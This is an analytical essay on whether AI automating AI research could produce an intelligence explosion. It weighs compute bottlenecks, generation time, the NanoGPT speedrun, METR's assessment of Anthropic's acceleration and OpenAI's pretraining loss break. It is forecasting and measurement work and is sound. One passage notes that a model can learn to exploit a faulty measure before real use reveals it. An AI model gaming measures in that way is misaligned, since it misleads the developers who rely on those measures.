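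Both values pass, but r_E only barely. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

The disagreements about algorithmic progress therefore affect whether an explosion looks possible. With the same growth in staff, efficiency gains of 2.1-fold a year would make r_E 0.86, while threefold gains would make it 1.28. But both growth rates are published estimates for training, whereas Tadepalli's condition concerns the compute needed to run models, which has rarely been measured.

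### Research labor and experiments

Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, but researchers also use compute to test their ideas. A compute bottleneck arises if every promising idea needs a large experiment, because a million extra researchers may then spend their time waiting for chips.

Its strength depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labor and experiment compute. When labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of compute to labor by σ%. When σ is high, either input can largely replace the other. For instance, researchers could design experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. At σ = 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, as when each taxi needs one driver.

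The usual formula for research effort with two inputs is

E = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is experiment compute, L is labor and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). If K stays at 1 and the weights are equal, adding labor has very different effects:

| Research labor | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
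| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how much labor is added. At σ = 0.5, for example, unlimited labor can only double it. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as technology advances, which means a negative β. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, the old condition, r > 1, is enough. If σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labor's weight, so the condition becomes (1 − γ)λ > β.

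Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought far more compute per employee. In the baseline model, this response implies a σ of 2.58, so labor and compute are strong substitutes and a bottleneck is unlikely.

Their other model assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. It therefore measures the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. That number is the company's research compute divided by the compute of its frontier runs, multiplied by a factor for how well it can extrapolate from smaller tests. Frontier runs grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their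 research budgets on compute. This version gives a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the model is right, extra AI researchers would add almost nothing without more experiments.

Better algorithms would not remove this limit. They multiply the effective compute for experiments and for the frontier run by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Getting better at extrapolating from small runs could help. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. But that is a one-time gain, and AI researchers would have to keep improving at extrapolation to keep overcoming the limit. Small runs predict the value of some changes better than others, and nobody has measured how often their results hold at the frontier.

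We cannot tell from the data which of the two models is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the model with frontier experiments, this assumption makes the number of experiments constant over the decade, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include employees who do no research. Companies know how much compute their experiments used, and publishing those figures would help more than refining the regression.

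A shortage of data may also constrain the loop. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. In programming and mathematics, models can generate attempts and learn from those a computer confirms are correct, but in biology the feedback may have to come from slow laboratory work.

### The time around the loop

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, with every small gain immediately making the AI researchers better. In practice, a developer has to test a change, train a model with it and put that model to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote. A quantity with a vertical asymptote passes every finite level before a particular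 date, as efficiency did in the calculation that reached infinity after 19 months.

Let Tₙ be the duration of the nth trip and Aₙ the AI's level after it. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time

Aₙ grows without limit as n increases

Each trip adds a finite amount to A, so A can pass every finite level before a given date only if infinitely many trips fit into the time available. This requires the trip durations Tₙ to shrink toward zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. If Tₙ is proportional to 1/n, the total time is infinite and there is no asymptote, even if each trip multiplies A by 2^A. If Tₙ is proportional to 1/n^1.01, the total time is finite and there is an asymptote, even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A.

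Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the total never exceeds four years. The model reaches infinity only because its later generations last seconds and then tiny fractions of a second. Any lower limit on generation time, even a day, rules out the asymptote.

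Generation times are currently far from zero, since frontier training runs can take three months or more. In the accelerating case above, the third doubling of efficiency takes less than three months and the ninth takes about two weeks. If each improvement had to wait for a new frontier run, keeping this pace would require several doublings from a single generation. Developers also have faster loops, such as redoing only the last stages of a model's training or improving the software tools around it. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

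He thinks an explosion would more likely pass through phases. Growth would speed up as AI removed human delays from the loop, settle into a steeper exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and eventually level off. This still allows very fast growth. If A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on, it would have no vertical asymptote but would be about 310 times larger after a year.

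Generation time also affects whether takeoff is continuous. If a company found four doublings of efficiency during one three-month training run, its next model could use all of them at once and have 16 times the effective compute. At the 2025 rates, that is slightly more than a year of progress in one release. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times.

### One compute projection with two dates

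Forecasters can also agree on how much compute will be available and still disagree about when AI will outperform top human experts. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adapts the forecasting model of Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. The adapted model assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year regardless of what AI achieves.

In this model, researchers run small experiments, repeat the best result at full scale, and hope that it makes the AI more useful. "Transfer" is the share of the small-scale gain that survives at full scale. "Validity" is how well the measured gain corresponds to what researchers want, such as an AI's ability to innovate. A change that raises a benchmark score at both scales without making the AI better at real work has good transfer and poor validity.

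The forecast depends on how quickly AI gets better at judging validity. If judgment of both transfer and validity improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI that beats experts arrives in June 2027. If judgment of validity improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, it arrives in February 2029. Compute grows about 5.6-fold in the twenty months between those dates, so the forecast does not tie the arrival of this AI to a fixed amount of compute.

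One reason to expect slower progress on validity is that feedback takes longer. An AI can practice predicting transfer because the full-scale run soon shows whether it was right. Evidence about validity comes later, from real use, and a model can learn to exploit a faulty measure in the meantime. But the figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and no experiment has measured the rate. An earlier revision of the same family of models was also sensitive to assumptions about research. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it used lower estimates of the speed-ups before that point.

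### Human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun

Some direct evidence on AI research under a fixed target comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training competition whose records Gundlach used to estimate algorithmic progress. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) explains that such contests are useful because the work resembles real AI research, many people have contributed over a long period, and AI agents can compete under similar conditions.

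According to The Decoder, 82 recorded improvements since May 2024 have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers the figure very uncertain. If it held for the whole history, the full speed-up would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

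AI agents had made only small contributions to that total when METR examined it. A year earlier, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Miller and colleagues, 2025) was still testing whether agents could repeat what people had already done. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent received the code behind one record, sometimes with hints, and had to reproduce the next improvement.

By May 2026, agents were setting records on a narrower version of the contest, in which the goal was to reach a given loss in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which the company let agents from OpenAI and Anthropic change the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network during training) and some related settings. Both agents beat the best human result of 2,990 steps, and the one running Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930.

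That is a gain of 2%, for which the agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips. At METR's rate, 2% would take a person about 32 hours, or $5,000. Even at a dollar an hour, the chips would have cost $14,000. The comparison is rough, since METR's rate comes from the main contest and leaves out the chips that people used. Prime Intellect was also using hardware that would otherwise have stood idle. Still, the number of experiments the agents needed is a reason to take the compute bottleneck seriously. These experiments averaged less than an hour and a half on one chip, so they don't show how well agents would do if they could do only ten large runs.

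To make such comparisons more precise, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon" for AI agents, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. If an agent finds the easy gains quickly and then stops improving, it beats a person on a small budget and loses on a large one. A rising horizon would show that agents were becoming able to sustain longer research efforts.

The speedrun does not test whether an agent can judge validity, meaning whether a measure is worth improving. Its organizers have already chosen the target, and a clock or a step counter determines who wins.

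### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, expects AI to keep improving at a rate that few other technologies have matched. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that AI speeds up progress much less than the impressive figures for its output imply. He also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI to avoid slowing down.

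The standard equation supports that last argument. As long as β is positive, research effort has to keep growing for progress to continue at a steady rate. AI companies have been increasing their staff about 2.4-fold a year, which they cannot do for long. AI labor may have to replace that growth before it can speed up progress. A company could therefore automate a large part of its research and see no acceleration.

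Anthropic's September 2026 figures show AI leading about a quarter of the company's research and development work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, responds that delegating tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and he expects this to limit the overall pace. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, also accepts that self-improvement is real but doubts that it leads to a fast takeoff.

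Naam's estimate and Tadepalli's r_E of 1.07 seem to conflict because they describe different things. Naam describes the current loop, in which people still do much of the work, whereas Tadepalli asks what would happen if the measured rates of automation and efficiency growth continued. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast the loop is strengthening, and Naam's evidence on that is dated. He wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, before OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss and METR published its assessment of Anthropic. He allowed that the picture could change, noting that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

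The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes the opposing case in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. AI went from failing high-school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, although there was little evidence that it could ask deep questions or open new fields. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. Persistent trial and error, combined with knowledge of many neighboring fields, could therefore achieve a lot. He expects AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030.

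In a later episode, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees with skeptics that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. His analogy with mathematics fits problems like the NanoGPT speedrun, where a computer can check each result. It fits less well where researchers have to decide what to measure, which ronbodkin expects AI to learn slowly.

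Tadepalli's model suggests how much such human work could matter. Suppose people remain necessary for 10% of research and AI labor becomes unlimited. If no other task can make up for that 10%, research output can rise at most tenfold. With Tadepalli's preferred value of ε, 0.61, the ceiling is about 370 times the output of the human staff alone. So research could speed up enormously even if Narayanan is right about the human bottleneck. But unless the human share kept shrinking, output would stop rising at that ceiling, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find.

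## Finding the cause of an observed speed-up

By late 2026, the leading companies' models had begun to improve about twice as fast as before on several measures. A steeper line on a plot of progress against date can come from larger training runs, better algorithms, AI doing part of the research, a new stage of training, or a fault in the measure. These causes have different implications for future progress. A company that has just trained an unusually large model can't make a similar jump in size until it has many more chips, whereas AI that makes researchers more productive can help them build AI that speeds them up further.

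Adjusting for compute tests whether larger training runs are the cause. Performance rises at a rate equal to the slope of F times (g_A + g_C). If this rate doubles while F and g_A stay the same, compute growth has to rise from g_C to 2g_C + g_A. At the 2025 rates of 4.5-fold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms, compute would have to grow about 61-fold a year, which anyone with access to a company's training records would notice.

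A plot of performance against training compute allows the same test. If only compute growth had sped up, new models would land slightly below the old line through the leading models, because algorithms would have had less time to improve between one level of compute and the next. If the new models land above the line, faster compute growth can't be the whole explanation. The plot can't distinguish between better algorithms, AI labor and a new training stage, since all three can raise performance at a given amount of compute.

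### The break in 2024

These causes were also hard to separate in an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

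The estimated break in ECI came five months before the first reasoning models. Scores are noisy and breakpoint estimates are imprecise, so the gap doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. The growing use of reinforcement learning could also have raised scores before any company marketed a model as a reasoning model.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain too. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate rose by about 110%, well above Epoch's 40%. METR had meanwhile revised the benchmark, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

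WeirdML V2, one of the four measures in Epoch AI's study of acceleration, didn't speed up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions, which may explain the steady trend. If so, the 2024 speed-up in the other three measures partly reflects which skills developers chose to train. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could easily go undetected.

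### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of a later acceleration comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic gave METR staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, and access to researchers who could explain them. The staff also reviewed data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees, but they did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

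METR found that AECI scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumptions behind the scale.

Those assumptions matter because an index of this kind has no natural unit. Epoch's mathematics index, for example, uses a standard formula from educational testing:

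probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a set of equally hard questions, raising a score from 50% to 80% takes the same increase in θ as raising it from 80% to 94%. When new models solve questions that every older model failed, the scores show that those questions are harder, but how much harder depends partly on how the analyst assumes difficulties are distributed. If the hardest questions are assumed to be farther apart, recent progress looks faster.

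METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on what it assumed about difficulty, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later growth look more dramatic.

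Unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. Including the unreleased models makes that interpretation hard to maintain and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let it put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

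METR has stronger evidence on compute than outsiders do because it saw Anthropic's training records. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But dprkay thinks METR's wording could mean only that compute didn't cause the steeper slope. In that case, Anthropic could still have made one unusually large increase in compute for Mythos Preview and then returned to its usual rate of growth.

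METR is less certain about what did cause the acceleration. It judges that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to code, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favored a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

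Anthropic said the evidence it redacted could help other developers move faster. Readers can check the benchmark analysis, whose estimates range from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling, but they can't check most of the evidence on what caused the acceleration. METR's access is a good reason to take its judgment seriously, but the 80% figure would need much more public support before anyone could base a precise forecast on it.

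The cause also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the models posed little catastrophic risk.

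### Late reinforcement learning at Anthropic

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't need AI researchers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) breaks the industry's ECI trend down by company and finds that the acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's. OpenAI overtook its rivals, so for a while its trend and the industry's were almost the same. Anthropic's models show no comparable break that year. Their break came in late 2025 and is visible in the public index without including any internal models.

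Each company sped up about twofold, once. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's speed-up and AI labor then caused a second one across the industry, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't be attributed to the same change in training, arriving about a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because agents were not good enough then.

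The timing supports this explanation for the start of Anthropic's acceleration. A new model doesn't speed up research immediately, because researchers have to learn to use it, test the ideas they find with it, and train another model. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months longer to show up in released models than improvements to the later stages. AI that caused a break in October 2025 would have had to be in use well before then, when agents were much weaker. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered a great deal at that point.

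Nostalgebraist has to explain why progress has stayed fast since then. METR had access to metrics on reinforcement learning and to the training compute for each stage, and it still attributed most of the October 2026 acceleration to AI. A late change in training should have shown up in those records. But a change in training can raise the growth rate for a year or more while a company expands it from a small share of its compute to a large one, so a steady slope after the break doesn't prove that AI labor caused the speed-up.

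These explanations differ more clearly in their predictions. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too high to double again. If reinforcement learning caused the faster pace, progress should slow once its share stops growing. If AI labor is the main cause, better models should keep adding research labor, though ideas may also become harder to find. OpenAI's ECI trend stayed steep for well over a year after its 2024 break, which could mean either that reinforcement learning takes a long time to reach its limit or that other improvements took over.

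### From twice the pace to ten times the labor

If AI did double Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Cotra calculates how much in three steps. Training compute wasn't growing faster, so algorithms had to account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms contributed a share w of past progress and the overall pace rises by a factor of ρ, the rate of algorithmic progress has to rise by a factor of

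m = 1 + (ρ − 1)/w

A doubled pace implies an m of 3 if algorithms accounted for half of past progress and 2.5 if they accounted for two-thirds, which gives Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. The 2025 estimates for pretraining put algorithms' share, w, at 42%, which would make m about 3.4. If we also count Anthropic's informal estimate of another factor of three a year from later training stages, w rises to 59% and m falls to 2.7. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

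The next step is to convert algorithmic progress into research labor. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally and combine as labor^0.5 × compute^0.5. If AI adds labor while experiment compute grows only as before, multiplying algorithmic progress by m requires m² times as much labor. A factor of 2 to 3 therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labor.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since several months at the faster pace have used up easy improvements sooner. She raises the figure to about tenfold, but warns that the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

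The second step is the most sensitive, because it depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which isn't the same as research compute. A company whose researchers have many more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. If experiment compute rises by the same factor as labor, the square no longer applies, because multiplying both labor and compute by x multiplies research effort by x.

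The following figures use Cotra's equal weights for labor and compute and leave out her last step. They are based on the assumptions that algorithms made up half of past progress and that the whole acceleration came from research labor and the compute added to support it.

| Overall pace | Algorithmic progress | Labor needed if experiment compute grows as before | Labor needed if experiment compute rises with it |
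|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 1.6× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× | 3× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× | 5× |

Across METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3, the increase in labor needed ranges from less than twofold to 25-fold. Cotra's tenfold figure is reasonable for the middle of the range, but only if the pace doubled and experiment compute had little extra growth.

Tadepalli uses a similar formula from Greenblatt, with exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for research compute. If a company increases both by the same proportion, 55% of the gain comes directly from labor and 45% from compute. If METR's 80% is split this way, AI is directly responsible for 44% of the acceleration, added research compute for 36%, and something else for the other 20%.

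The calculation assumes that the cost per chip doesn't rise as a company adds research compute. In practice, Anthropic would have to buy chips in a tight market or divert them from training and serving customers. If the cost rose steeply, Anthropic would have added little compute, and AI labor would account for more of the speed-up. Tadepalli estimates that the cost of the next unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute for AI's share to return to 80%.

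Tadepalli's split and METR's 80% can both be right, because they measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra research compute only because AI had given its researchers more to test, without AI it would have bought less, and the acceleration from those chips would have disappeared too. In that sense, AI caused all 80%. But if a government had capped Anthropic's research compute, AI alone would have produced only part of the speed-up. The second case is the relevant one for a takeoff on fixed hardware.

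Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as one where the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have its technical employees do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Such a speed-up is more useful than having four times as many employees, who would have to divide the work and coordinate with one another.

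There is little independent evidence for a tenfold uplift. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff's average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes that this is close to her figure, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, because people voted with emoji and may have been thinking mainly of tasks that AI does well.

Estimates based on code output are lower. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates how much this would speed up research if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. All of Kwa's models give an uplift of more than twofold, and one with equal weights for coding and other work gives √8, or 2.8-fold. With the same weights, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would require a hundredfold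 increase in code. Cotra's figure could still be right, because it is for several months later and includes help with other work. But most of the uplift would have to come from something other than the code output of early 2026.

### Davidson's update on an intelligence explosion

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow. He breaks the feedback loop into three links and asks how much the assessment strengthens each one.

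A modest rise in ECI seems to have produced a large increase in research labor, so that link is much stronger than he had thought. The link between labor and total research effort is only somewhat stronger than he had thought. Experiment compute did not stop progress from speeding up about twofold, which he takes as evidence against economists who expect a severe compute bottleneck. A milder bottleneck could still appear later, and some gains may depend on algorithms whose benefits depend on scale.

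The evidence against a severe bottleneck depends on the numbers that METR and Tadepalli dispute. At σ = 0.5, extra labor can at most double research effort. If algorithms made up half of past progress, the overall pace could then rise to at most 1.5 times its old level. A speed-up of 1.4 would be consistent with such a bottleneck, while a true speed-up of 2 would rule it out unless Anthropic had also increased its experiment compute.

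Davidson also slightly raises his estimate of the last link, from research effort to better models, because some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning rather than additional research. He points out that people who doubt AI labor caused the acceleration still have to explain it, and one explanation is that each unit of research now produces more progress than they expected. But if reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost while companies increased its share of compute, the boost is weak evidence about the returns on future research. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two or three times faster even without an explosion.

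### OpenAI's loss curve

The sharpest break is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out text from its codebase. Cotra and Denain plotted them against release date and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They also plotted an internal OpenAI model but left it out of the fit.

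The average probability that a model assigned to the correct next token had been rising by about 2% a year, then began rising by about 17% a year. This average is the geometric mean over all tokens, which is what the loss measures.

A sevenfold acceleration in loss is much harder to explain than a twofold acceleration in an index. Under a scaling law, loss falls at a rate of

α × (L − L∞) × (g_A + g_C)

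If the scaling law stays the same, the exponential growth rate of effective compute has to become about seven times larger. Effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year in 2025 and would have to grow about a hundred-million-fold a year instead. The required rate rises further as the loss approaches its floor, because the factor L − L∞ shrinks. No plausible combination of chips and AI researchers could produce that growth, so some other part of the explanation must be different.

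Progress may appear to speed up because the earlier rate was unusually slow. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research paying off at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for at least one more very large run. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used a compute overhang to scale up in several steps.

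Some hypothetical growth rates show why this explanation is attractive. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had only been doubling each year, a decline 7.1 times as fast would require about 137-fold growth a year. Two years of growth at the usual 13.5-fold rate would be about 182-fold. A company that postponed growth and then made two years' worth in one year could therefore produce a break of about the observed size without any help from AIs doing research.

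gw doesn't claim to have proved this, only that it is the explanation others have to beat. It fits public accounts of OpenAI's difficulties and explains why the break is so large. It also predicts that the steep decline will be temporary, since OpenAI can use its backlog of ideas and spare hardware only once. AI labor may still have helped to clear the backlog faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who thinks that more efficient use of compute, and not just more compute, explains a large part of the acceleration. But old human ideas and new AI-assisted ones would both raise efficiency, so a gain in efficiency can't tell them apart.

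### Faults in the measure

How a model divides text into tokens can also change its loss per token. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's total loss on it is 500, or 0.5 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 1,100 shorter tokens and the total stays at 500, the loss per token falls to about 0.45, although the model predicts the file no better. Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the file avoids the problem. A change of tokenizer would shift the loss per token once, at the first model that used it, so it could make a break look larger but couldn't cause a steady decline over several models with the same tokenizer.

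The choice of test text matters more for a lasting change of slope. OpenAI's series measures how well a model predicts OpenAI's code. If newer models trained on much more code, or on code from the same period and with the same libraries as the test files, their loss would fall faster on this code than on other text. If AI wrote part of the test code, later models from the same company might also predict its style easily. Keeping the test files out of the training data prevents a model from memorizing them but doesn't prevent either effect.

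OpenAI's loss departs from its trend, but two broader measures of its models' capabilities, ECI and MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December 5 research note in which METR tries to explain this discrepancy. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. This explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

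Suppose an index rises by 14 points every year. In the first year, 2 of those points come from a better base model and 12 from better use of long answers. In the second year, 8 come from the base model and 6 from long answers. The loss curve would bend sharply downward while the index kept rising in a straight line. The acceleration in pretraining would be real, but it would only have made up for shrinking gains from long answers.

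The indexes may also have missed part of an acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) finds that the skills most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. An index based on tests that the best models have nearly mastered can't register much further progress. So we can't tell just from a straight index and a bent loss curve which better reflects what OpenAI's models can do.

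### Data that would separate the causes

Pretraining loss is useful for testing nostalgebraist's explanation because it leaves out reinforcement learning. On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. If the loss of Anthropic's base models kept to its old trend through late 2025 while AECI sped up, the cause would have to be mainly in later training or in the benchmarks. If both sped up together, reinforcement learning alone would be a poor explanation. OpenAI's 2026 break can't be a simple repeat of its 2024 break, since more reinforcement learning doesn't directly lower a base model's loss.

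A curve plotted against the date still can't separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms. To separate them, the companies would have to publish the training compute behind each point, divided into pretraining and reinforcement learning. They could also retrain small models with the methods of 2024 and of 2026, using the same compute and tokenizer, and compare them on several kinds of new text. Any part of the break in OpenAI's curve that this comparison didn't explain would have to come from larger runs, scale-dependent algorithms, or peculiarities of its test code.

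The age of the ideas would help distinguish delayed research from AI labor. Companies that test every change to their training methods have records of when each change first worked. If gw is right, most improvements in OpenAI's 2026 models should date from 2024 and 2025. If AI labor was the main cause, researchers should have found unusually many of them after capable agents became available. The records might also show who or what proposed each one. Monthly figures for headcount and experiment compute would show whether the extra discoveries came from AI, new employees or more chips.

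A company could measure the effect of AI labor more directly by randomly assigning research projects to teams with its newest model, teams with a model from a year earlier, and teams with no AI, and giving them all the same compute for experiments. If the teams with the newest model found several times as many useful improvements, that would be much stronger evidence for Cotra's estimate than a Slack poll. Repeating the trial with more compute for experiments would show how much of the gain depends on chips, which Tadepalli and METR leave open.

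Otherwise, outsiders will have to wait for more models. OpenAI's loss should level off toward its old trend if a backlog and spare hardware caused the break, and Anthropic's pace should slow if reinforcement learning has reached its limit. Continued acceleration after that would be good evidence for AI labor, provided compute wasn't also growing faster. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because AI could be adding more and more research labor while the remaining ideas got harder to find.

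## From a smooth metric to what an actor can do

Small changes in loss can accompany very large changes in ability that the loss figures alone would not suggest. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test files and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models gave the right next token an average probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

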